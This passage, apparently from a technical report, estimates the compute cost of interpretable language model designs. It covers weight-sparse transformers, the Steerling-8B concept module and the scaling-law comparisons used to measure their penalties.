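If the interpretable model needs 2 times as much compute for training and 3 times as much for inference, and the baseline uses equal compute on both, the lifetime penalty is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. If inference makes up 90 per cent of the baseline's compute, the penalty is 2.9. Training and inference compute have to be measured in the same unit, and both models have to serve the same amount of use.

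A training penalty usually comes with an inference penalty, even if the design doesn't increase the compute needed to run a model of a given size. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, a model with four times the training compute has about twice the parameters, so it needs about twice as much compute to produce each token. If training and inference use equal compute, a training penalty of 4 therefore gives a lifetime penalty of about 3. The developer could also train a smaller model on more text, which would raise p_T and lower p_I.

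Inference overhead also depends on whether it is measured in operations or time. An ordinary language model processes one new position for each token it writes. When Madsen and colleagues tested Steerling-8B on benchmarks, it processed blocks of 64 positions and filled in one position per pass, which takes about 64 times as many operations per token. The difference in time can be far smaller, because a chip serving a single user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and can process 64 positions almost as fast as one. The extra computation comes from the diffusion design, so an ordinary next-token model with the same concept module would avoid it.

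### Losses that can't be matched directly

On the capability side, loss is the simplest thing to match, provided that it means the same for both models. Loss per token doesn't, if their *tokenisers*, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Researchers correct for this by converting to bits per byte of text:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

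If a baseline has a loss of 2.4 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, its loss is 0.87 bits per byte. An interpretable model with a loss of 2.6 nats per token and tokens that average 4.5 bytes has a loss of 0.83 bits per byte, so it is the better predictor. With the exponent of 0.06 and no irreducible loss, as in the earlier conversions, the interpretable model's penalty is 3.8 when matching on nats per token and 0.53 when matching on bits per byte.

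No such conversion exists between next-token models and diffusion models. A next-token model assigns an exact probability to a text. Calculating that probability for a diffusion model takes too much computation, so researchers estimate an upper bound on the loss by masking random parts of the text and averaging the model's errors on them. The result depends heavily on how much of the text they mask. When Madsen and colleagues applied four common estimators to the same diffusion models, the losses differed by up to a nat. The exponent of the fitted scaling law ranged from 0.039 to 0.071, so a loss 5 per cent higher could correspond to anywhere from 2.0 to 3.5 times the compute. The team therefore compared each model that had a concept module only with a model of the same type that lacked one.

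An interpretable model may train on several objectives at once. Only its error in predicting text is comparable with the baseline's loss, so the comparison has to exclude penalties for misassigned concepts. The model also has to make its own concept predictions during the test, because it won't have labels when it is in use. For most of the training in their scaling experiments, Madsen and colleagues replaced these predictions with the labels about half the time.

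### Equal loss and equal skill

Matching on loss makes sense only if two models with the same loss are about equally good at other tasks. The best evidence that they are comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which tests ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Models of every size, trained with every method, fall on a single curve when their skills are plotted against validation loss in bits per byte. Small models get almost nothing right on some of the tests, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On those tests, the paper measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which rises before the model can produce that answer itself.

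*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found looser agreement between loss and accuracy. Every method that altered the training text so that the model could learn more from it beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0 per cent, but ranking the models by loss gave a slightly different order from ranking them by accuracy. Scores on single tests were too noisy to separate similar methods.

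Both papers changed the training text or the way the model saw it. An interpretability constraint usually changes the network, and loss is then a less reliable guide to capability. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide network with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers after the same 250 billion tokens, yet did slightly worse on downstream tests. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found a similar mismatch among models of the same family and size that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. In three of the five groups it examined, some models with a lower loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

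*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains why a model's loss can rise without its multiple-choice accuracy falling. Loss depends on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends only on whether that answer is more probable than the wrong ones. Suppose further training raises the loss on the right answer from 2.0 to 2.2 nats and on the best wrong answer from 2.3 to 2.9. The model has become worse at predicting the text but better at choosing the right answer, because the gap between the two answers has grown from 0.3 to 0.7 nats. The paper reports this pattern in next-token models that had begun to overfit their training text.

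The text used to measure loss matters too. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that learns to predict concepts in its internal representation. Loss and test scores improved together in the first stage of training, but in the second stage, lower final losses went with worse scores, probably because the new training text was less like the tests.

Benchmark averages avoid some of these problems but are often too coarse to distinguish models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that when two architectures score within a point of each other, the experiment often can't tell them apart, which doesn't show that they are equivalent. Benchmark averages hid differences between models of the same size that appeared once the models had to retrieve a fact from among 500 tokens of background text. Even models with 8 billion parameters scored close to chance on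 reasoning tests, so those tests could hardly have revealed a difference.

Average loss can be especially misleading for interpretable designs, because a constraint may damage one skill and spare the rest. For example, a model that predicts through broad topics might have only slightly higher average loss but be bad at copying an unfamiliar name from earlier in a text. Loss is still a reasonable basis for the main estimate when both models share a tokeniser, a training objective and most of their architecture. Separate tests of retrieval and reasoning would then show whether either skill suffers much more than the average.

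A score near chance is a poor basis for a penalty, because large differences in compute barely change it. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, Steerling-8B scored 29.8 per cent at the end of pretraining and 46.4 per cent after the additional training stage. A penalty based on MMLU would have been very different at these two points, although the additional stage increased training compute by only about an eighth.

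### The effect of post-training

For several years, pretraining compute gave a rough ranking of OpenAI's models, since each generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI already considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

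The explanation is *post-training*, the further training that follows pretraining. Much of it is now *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that new post-training techniques allow the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the total budget.

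A penalty measured on pretrained models may not hold for the finished products. Suppose an interpretable model needs three times the baseline's pretraining compute to match its capability, and reinforcement learning then cuts the baseline's requirement tenfold. If it also cuts the interpretable model's requirement tenfold, the penalty on pretraining compute stays at 3. If it cuts that requirement fivefold, the penalty rises to 6, and if twentyfold, it falls to 1.5. The published results on Steerling-8B don't show which is most likely, because Madsen and colleagues stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

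Reinforcement learning also makes inference part of training compute, since the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. The lifetime formula works here too, with reinforcement learning in place of inference. A design that takes little compute to pretrain but is slow to run needs more training compute as this stage grows.

Post-training can also change the model's interpretability. Madsen and colleagues measure how much the named concepts in Steerling-8B overlap with the unnamed ones, where less overlap is better. This score rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during fine-tuning, while two of their other measures improved slightly. The interpretability and capability scores therefore have to come from the same finished model.

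### Equal tuning and equal data

Developers can easily choose a weak baseline by accident, and so understate the penalty, because they naturally spend more time tuning their own design. Using the same settings for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Madsen and colleagues used one learning rate for every size and type of model in their scaling experiments, and it may suit one type better than another. Gundlach and colleagues tuned LSTMs and transformers separately. They also turned off the LSTM's dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. Dropout was standard in earlier work on LSTMs, but with plentiful text, removing it lowered the LSTM's loss considerably. If they had kept it, they would have overestimated the LSTM's penalty.

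The ranges of compute should overlap as well. Madsen and colleagues trained their ordinary models with budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and those with concept modules with 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20. They chose a higher range for the models with concept modules because, in the smallest models, the module is larger than the rest of the network. Above 10^20 FLOP, estimating the penalty requires extrapolating the ordinary models' curve.

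Differences in training data can hide a compute penalty completely. Published estimates, which Gundlach and colleagues consider highly uncertain, equate better tokenisers with 1.68 times the compute and better text selection with up to 3 times. An interpretable model that had both advantages over its baseline could therefore have a fivefold compute penalty and appear to have none. Data suited to a particular test can have an even larger effect. In one trial, Madsen and colleagues continued training Steerling-8B on 10 billion tokens, half of them mathematical, and its GSM8K score rose from 14 to 44 per cent. This took less than 1 per cent of the model's training compute. Comparing Steerling-8B with other teams' open models therefore can't isolate the penalty from its concept module, because the models differ in data and training recipe as well as design.

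Concept labels are also training data. To separate their benefit from the capability lost to the constraint, a researcher could train a second baseline that learns to predict the same labels as a side task but doesn't use them to predict text.

A compute penalty is interpretable only if its authors also report:

- the target loss or score, the text or tests behind it, and the tokeniser and training objective of each model
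- the interpretability score, measured on the same version of the model
- the unit of compute, what the count includes, and each model's utilisation if the unit is operations
- whether the figure covers labelling, experiments and inference, and if so, how much use it assumes
- the stage of training at which they compared the models
- the baseline's architecture and data, and how much tuning each model received
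- the range of compute they tested, and how far the figure extrapolates beyond it

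## Weight-sparse transformers and their reported 100- to 1,000-fold cost

Gao and colleagues, who developed weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They published the work in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The estimate is rough and combines several sources of extra compute. Better engineering could remove some of them, but others seem inherent to any network with few connections that can be placed anywhere.

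### Training a network with few connections

The models closely resemble GPT-2, an ordinary transformer from 2019. Most have eight layers, which read from and write to the *residual stream*, a shared set of 2,048 numbers for each token. With GPT-2's usual proportions, the layers of such a model have about 400 million weights, nearly all of which are zero after training.

At each step, the training program updates every weight as usual, including those at zero. It then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight that was set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace another.

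The network starts out dense. Over the first half of training, the fraction of weights it keeps falls linearly to its final value, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For the largest and sparsest models, the team got better results by spreading the decline over 80 per cent of training. The team multiplies the learning rate by the inverse square root of the fraction of weights left, so it is about 32 times larger when one weight in 1,000 remains. Without this adjustment, starting dense brought no benefit.

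Two features ease the sparsity constraint. Each neuron and attention channel normally keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer of them become permanently inactive. The model also has a dense table, with an entry for every pair of tokens, that adjusts each prediction based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. The table has about 4 million entries, but a person can read any of them directly.

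Two of OpenAI's models generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive Python code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full variety of Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part. The team hoped that easy data would let small models develop interesting circuits, but the estimated penalty therefore comes from a much narrower task than modelling ordinary text.

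### Why sparsity should cost compute

The superposition hypothesis predicts a large compute penalty for giving each concept its own neuron. Suppose a dense layer represents 10,000 concepts with 1,000 neurons. A layer with one neuron per concept needs 10,000 neurons, and the matrix connecting two such layers has 100 times as many entries because each dimension is ten times larger.

If only 1 per cent of those entries are nonzero, the wide network has as many working connections as the dense one, but a chip that multiplies every entry, including the zeros, does 100 times as much work. With layers 32 times as wide and 0.1 per cent of the entries nonzero, it does about 1,000 times as much. These figures are invented, but they happen to match the reported range, so multiplication by zero could account for most of the penalty. That would require each connection in the sparse network to contribute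 about as much to capability as each connection in the dense one, which nobody has shown.

The best controlled evidence on superposition comes from models with sparse activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, keeping the weights dense but allowing only a few neurons in each layer to be active at once. Each layer of their main model had 8,192 neurons, of which 8 could be active for any token. They then trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers, and each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse ones. This shows that a dense layer can pack concepts together as the superposition hypothesis describes, but not that ordinary networks do so without being trained to copy a sparse layer.

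Another of their results fits the hypothesis less well. They had a language model describe each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which other texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50 per cent. A dense model as wide as the sparse one, with eight times as many neurons as the loss-matched model, reached only 67 per cent. If models mixed concepts only because they had too few neurons, the extra width should have helped more. Even 8,192 neurons may be too few, but training seems to use extra neurons to separate concepts only when something forces it to.

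In the same experiment, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss, or about 5.7 times as many weights once attention is included. Both models trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens, so the sparse one used roughly 5.7 times as much compute. This ratio is probably too low, because the dense model saw more than 1,000 tokens per weight, and a larger dense model trained on less text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute. Even so, limiting neuron activity seems to require far less extra compute than removing 99.9 per cent of the weights. But it leaves each neuron connected to every channel of the residual stream, which makes it harder to trace how a neuron gets its input.

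Making a transformer's weights sparse only partly separates its functions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each deletion mattered, and tested the rule on new text. They found a reliable rule for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Gao's team likewise found concepts spread over several neurons in the circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that their layers may need to be far wider, with millions of neurons instead of thousands, or that a little superposition may be useful to any network. If wider layers are needed, a fully readable model would have an even higher compute penalty than the one they report.

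### What the estimate is based on

The 100- to 1,000-fold range appears in the paper's list of limitations. It doesn't come from scaling laws fitted to sparse and dense models, and it isn't tied to a target loss or level of interpretability. The main chart, which OpenAI also published in its post, plots each model's loss against the size of its circuits and uses colour to show the total number of weights. It has no axis for compute.

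A reader also could not easily derive the penalty from the other charts, because the team ran many of the experiments at different times with slightly different settings and warns that numbers from different plots are hard to compare. The estimate is best read as an order-of-magnitude figure from people who had trained many such models. The range may also be wide partly because the penalty varies between models, since one with 1 per cent of its weights left should have a smaller penalty than one with 0.1 per cent.

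The reported range of 100 to 1,000 applies to both training and inference. One would expect equal penalties of 100 if the sparse model were 100 times larger than its dense counterpart and trained on the same amount of text. If the developers had instead followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule and increased size and text together, a training penalty of 100 would come with an inference penalty of only about 10.

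Loss seems a fair basis for comparing sparse and dense models on this data, because largely the same tokens are hard for both. The correlation in token difficulty is about as strong as between two dense models that differ only in their random starting point, so there is no sign that sparsity severely damages one skill while leaving the rest intact.

At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 100-fold compute penalty corresponds to about four and a half years of better methods, and a 1,000-fold penalty to more than six and a half. Training a sparse model as good as Chinchilla, a 2022 model, would take between 6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP if the 100- to 1,000-fold range held at that size. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain a frontier model this way. They aim instead for a fully interpretable model of roughly GPT-3's ability, which they hope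 would help develop a general theory of cognition.

### Where the compute goes

Most of a modern chip's arithmetic capacity is in its tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Tensor cores require numbers in regular, contiguous blocks, but the nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered. A program can either multiply all the weights on the tensor cores, including the zeros, or multiply just the nonzero weights on the slower circuits.

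Based on peak speeds alone, the second option should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero, but in the team's tests it was faster only below 1 per cent. If the time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights below 1 per cent, a model with 0.1 per cent of its weights left could do these multiplications about ten times faster than on tensor cores. Recent chips can also multiply matrices up to twice as fast when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

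Training would benefit much less than inference. It involves three multiplications of about the same size: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back through the network and one to calculate how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense arrays, and its result is needed even for the zero weights, to determine which of them should become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times faster.

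Starting from a dense network adds to this. When the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100 per cent to almost nothing over the first half of training, the average over the whole run is about 25 per cent. With ideal software for sparse multiplication, the first two multiplications would then take a quarter of their present time and the third would take as long as before:

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

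So ideal software would only halve the compute that the present training method needs. Reducing it further requires changing the method. The team suggests using an approximate search for connections to restore, or spreading the search over many steps. It has also reached similar final losses with schedules that remove most of the weights in the first few steps.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, is also dense. It stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. This mainly takes up memory, but training got noticeably worse when the team discarded most of the averages. Some compute also goes into dead neurons, which never become active. The team hopes to revive more of them by resetting their weights, but this may not be enough in very sparse networks. Korznikov and colleagues reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, and 22.9 per cent were still dead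 in their widest and sparsest model.

Gao's team believes the engineering problems are tractable, except that sparse multiplication cannot match the efficiency of dense multiplication. Because the weights are scattered, even a chip designed for sparse models would have to route each number individually from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, and wiring that allows any connection takes up space. A chip for dense matrices passes numbers along a fixed grid and can use that space for more arithmetic circuits.

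The argument seems sound for scattered weights. It rules out equal speed, but it doesn't show how close a sparse chip could come, so it doesn't imply a 100-fold penalty. It also doesn't apply to designs that switch off whole blocks of weights, such as mixtures of experts.

### How size and training text move the frontier

The penalty at a fixed level of interpretability depends on how a developer uses additional compute. Gao's team measured interpretability by the size of the circuit left after they removed everything unnecessary for a simple task. When they kept fewer nonzero weights in a network of a given total size, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. When they enlarged the network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits shrank and the loss fell. The larger network can spread the same number of connections over more neurons.

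Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it gave no clear improvement in the trade-off at the amounts of text the team tried. This matters for the penalty because an ordinary developer can increase model size and training text together. With a fixed amount of text, the loss can't fall below a certain floor, however large the model. If small circuits required a fixed amount of text, the penalty would grow without limit as the target loss approached that floor.

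The real situation may be better than this. Since larger networks have smaller circuits, a developer could increase network size and training text together so that their effects on circuit size cancel out. It is not known whether this would work well enough to keep the penalty constant, and finding out would take IsoFLOP sweeps of sparse models at a fixed circuit size. However, the number of nonzero weights has to grow eventually, because a fixed number can hold only so much information, and the team found it hard to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of them. Barez and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem in their 2026 survey.

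### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

One way around the extra compute is to keep using a dense model and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao's team connects the two with *bridges*, linear maps that translate each model's activity into the other's at each layer. The sparse model is trained to predict text and to meet three other objectives: the translations should be accurate in both directions, the sparse model should give the dense model's predictions when its remaining layers run on translated dense activity, and the dense model should still give those predictions when its remaining layers run on translated sparse activity.

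The team tested this on two small tasks with four-layer models. In the first, a channel of the sparse model recorded whether a string of Python code opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The team changed that channel as if the string had opened with a single mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The second task was to predict whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect there was in the right direction but weaker.

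Bridges remove the inference penalty, because the dense model handles inference, but not the training penalty. Training a sparse model to be as capable as the dense one still takes 100 to 1,000 times the dense model's training compute. If the dense model uses equal compute for training and inference, a training penalty of 100 means the lifetime penalty falls from 100 to about 51. The team proposes explaining less of the model by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which has to be checked against the dense model like any other.

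Models can also be made sparse after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of already trained models sparse and reports that fewer components take part in each behaviour. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace every attention and MLP weight matrix in GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse matrices. After brief fine-tuning, the model had a loss of 3.44 nats. They also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, and it had a loss of 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion, 140 times as many.

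This saves a lot of compute for someone who already has the dense model, but the 140-fold difference excludes the compute used to train GPT-2, which a compute penalty would have to include. The constraint is also much milder, since about 68 per cent of the weights are zero instead of 99.9 per cent. Yan and colleagues repeat the original paper's range of 100 to 1,000 without making a new estimate.

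In a follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) rewrote the training code and found that the new version ran about three times faster. This reduces the chip-hours needed for training but not the number of operations. Drori also found that the extracted circuits sometimes work differently from the full model, so the extra compute may produce less interpretability than circuit size suggests.

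Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs, with 0 to 90 per cent of their weights set to zero. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens, so all used about the same compute, counting multiplications by zero. With 75 per cent of the weights at zero, accuracy stayed high when the training problems had similar formats but dropped when the formats varied more. The penalty for mild sparsity may therefore be small on a narrow task and grow with the variety of the data, although high accuracy on an easy test can also hide a difference in the compute needed.

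## Language models that predict through named concepts

A concept module constrains a model much less than sparse weights do. It leaves the transformer unchanged, and only the last step, from the model's final internal state to its prediction, becomes readable. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B around such a module, report that it shifts a model's scaling by a "small, fixed" offset. Their evidence makes a modest compute penalty plausible, but they don't quantify the penalty, and their fitted curves imply that it changes with scale.

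### How the concept module works

For each prediction, a transformer produces a vector h, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies h by a matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The concept module first rewrites h as a sum of three vectors:

h = k + u + ε

The vector k comes from the *known concepts*, the 33,732 topics and styles that the developers named before training, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm. A small network takes h as input and gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own vector, and k is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its concept's activation. The vector u comes from 101,196 *unknown concepts*, which work the same way but start without names, so training determines what they represent. The *residual* ε is h minus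 k and u.

The logits depend linearly on h, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the parts of h. Suppose the logit for the word "penalty" is 6.0. The concept of football might contribute 3.5, the concept of tax law −0.5, the unknown concepts 2.0 and the residual 1.0. A person can see that football contributed most, and can remove its contribution to see what the model would have predicted without it. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one prediction, so the list is fairly short. But the module doesn't explain why the transformer activated the football concept, because the 32 layers that produced h are as hard to interpret as those of any other model.

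Steerling-8B trains on four objectives at once. The first is to predict the text. The second is to recognise the known concepts. The labels cover whole passages and don't say which token expresses a concept, so the training program combines the activations at the individual tokens into a probability that the concept appears anywhere in the passage:

P(passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at three tokens, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The third objective trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. The fourth discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. The program also applies dropout to the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

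Because of the residual, the module does not limit what the finished model can compute. ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to h. Attaching the module to an ordinary model would therefore leave its predictions unchanged, however inaccurate the concepts were. The third and fourth objectives also adjust only the unknown concepts, not the transformer. Any loss of capability must therefore come from the module's extra operations, from teaching the transformer to recognise 33,732 concepts, or from the dropout and the use of labels in place of predictions during training. These effects are mild compared with deleting 99.9 per cent of the weights.

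Madsen and colleagues trained a stricter version with about 1.5 billion parameters and no residual. Its loss stayed well above that of the version with a residual. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning on which guessing gives 25 per cent, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. They kept the residual because of these results and because they didn't know how the gap in performance would change at larger scale.

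Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement released with the model's weights, reports that removing the residual after training has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the other experiment's result because Steerling-8B had already learned to work without its residual, whereas the other model was trained without one from the start. Benchmark scores can also hold steady while loss rises. Measuring Steerling-8B's loss without its residual would show how much compute the stricter version loses at that size.

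### The argument from the Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the general case for expecting a small penalty. For many problems, a large number of models perform almost equally well but work differently inside. The *Rashomon set* consists of all the models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best model's. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains some models that people can understand, so a developer who looks for one may not have to give up any accuracy.

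Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that these sets are large in practice, but they use the idea mainly to argue against post-hoc interpretability. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite explanations for the same prediction, so explaining one of them may reveal little about the problem itself. Fixing the list of concepts before training at least gives the explanations from every training run the same vocabulary.

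The Rashomon set argument doesn't settle how much extra compute a readable model needs. The argument depends on how much additional loss still counts as almost equally good. A model whose loss is 5 per cent higher than the best might qualify, yet closing that gap would take more than twice the compute. Even if a readable model exists, it may still take a lot of compute to find, as in the learning-theory example of short rules that no known method finds efficiently.

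The argument also depends on what counts as readable. If attaching a concept module is enough, every ordinary model has an equally accurate readable version, and Rudin's claim is true but uninteresting. It becomes an empirical claim if the residual has to be small and the concepts have to match their names. Rudin's own examples are mostly predictions from tables of data, such as criminal records, where the columns already have a meaning. A scaling study could test whether Rudin's claim also holds for language models.

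### What the scaling study measured

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token (autoregressive) models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they ran an IsoFLOP sweep at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget, all on the same filtered web text. The transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the module.

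The learning rate fell to zero over the last fifth of each run, which noticeably reduces the loss. Other researchers have saved compute by skipping this stage and applying a constant correction to the loss. The team tried a similar shortcut but got inconsistent results, so it ran the final stage separately for every checkpoint. For the diffusion models with the module, running that stage changed the exponent relating the best model size to compute from 0.57 to 0.69, but it barely changed the exponent for loss, which matters more here.

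| Model family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Irreducible loss in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The minus signs mean that loss falls as compute rises. The two columns come from separate fits, the first without an irreducible loss and the second with one, so they can't be combined into a single curve.

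The comparison between models with and without the module covers a little over one order of magnitude of compute. The largest budget is 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for models with the module. The team describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude, but the range is that wide only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no ordinary counterpart.

Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability. A diffusion model learns to work with masked tokens, so replacing a word in the prompt with a mask is a fair test of what the model would have done without that word. An ordinary next-token model never learns to handle masked tokens. Comparing diffusion models only with other diffusion models isolates the effect of the module, as the team intended, but excludes any capability lost by choosing diffusion. Someone replacing an ordinary next-token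 model with Steerling-8B would have to count both effects.

### Testing the claim of a fixed offset

Guide Labs has described the offset in several ways. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax" and reported that the fitted lines for models with and without the module were essentially parallel. Madsen and colleagues likewise claimed the "same slope and a small constant gap" in a summary published on the company's website in June 2026, but their technical report said that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a fixed amount.

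Parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes mean a constant compute penalty, whereas a constant gap in nats means a growing one. If the exponents differ, the lines aren't parallel. The team fitted only one exponent to each family, so any exponent shift in this study will necessarily look fixed.

The exponents in the table imply a shrinking penalty. In terms of the interpretable model's compute, C_I, the penalty is proportional to

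C_I^(1 − g_I/g_U)

where g_I and g_U are the exponents with and without the module, ignoring their minus signs. For the autoregressive models, the power is 1 − 0.070/0.060, or about −0.17, so a thousandfold increase in compute shrinks the penalty about 3-fold. For the diffusion models it is about −0.36, and the penalty shrinks about 12-fold. Over the 31-fold range of budgets that the team used for models with the module, the reductions would be about 1.8-fold and 3.4-fold.

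These estimates are very sensitive to the exponents. With opposite ends of their 90 per cent intervals, the reduction over three orders of magnitude could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 5-fold for the autoregressive models and from 4-fold to 39-fold for the diffusion models. The intervals reflect only the scatter of the points around the fitted curves, not other errors such as those from using the same learning rate for every model.

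Extrapolating the exponents soon gives absurd results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the penalty is 3 when the interpretable model trains with 10^19 FLOP.

| Compute of the interpretable model | Implied penalty, autoregressive | Implied penalty, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP (smallest budget with the module) | 3 | 3 |
| 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP (largest budget in the sweep) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
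| 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP (Steerling-8B) | 0.7 | 0.12 |

In the last row, a diffusion model with the module would need only an eighth of the compute of an ordinary one. Concept labels might help a model learn a little faster, but an eightfold saving would be the largest efficiency gain from any technique in years. It is much more likely that the exponents don't hold beyond the measured range.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed library of concepts, which is far too big for the smallest models. The module's share of the parameters shows this. The last column uses their formula for counting operations, and the row for Steerling-8B is approximate.

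| Transformer size | Module's share of all parameters | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million (the "10M" model) | 89% | 190% |
| 198 million | 38% | 31% |
| 780 million | 18% | 14% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 4% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% | 3% |

The module grows in proportion to the transformer's width, whereas the transformer grows with the number of layers times the square of its width. The extra operations therefore add very little to the penalty in a large model, unless the developers also enlarge the library. They hope to reach millions of concepts, which would offset some of this advantage.

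However, the extra operations can't account for all of the steeper slope. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size is around 200 million parameters for a budget of 10^19 FLOP and around 1.4 billion for 3.1 × 10^20. Between those sizes, the module's operations fall from 31 per cent of the transformer's to about 10 per cent, which would shrink the penalty by a factor of 1.2, whereas the exponents imply factors of 1.8 and 3.4. If the team's explanation is right, most of the difference must come from the module's effect on small transformers, perhaps because recognising 33,732 concepts uses capacity that they need for predicting text. Training small models with smaller concept libraries would test this and show whether the two lines become parallel.

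### The missing multiplier

The exponents show how the penalty changes but not how large it is. Calculating its size also requires the height of each curve, or just the best loss at each budget. Madsen and colleagues plot these losses but don't tabulate them, and their appendices list exponents without the matching coefficients.

The team trained models with and without the module at the same two compute budgets, 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and at nearly the same third budget, about 10^20. Given the lowest loss for each family at those budgets, anyone could use the scaling law for ordinary models to calculate the penalty at three scales. This would take only a dozen numbers, which the team almost certainly has.

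The word "small" is hard to interpret on its own, because a gap in loss that looks negligible on a chart can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the ordinary models' scaling exponents, a 3 per cent higher loss corresponds to a compute penalty of a factor of about 1.6 for autoregressive models and 1.7 for diffusion models.

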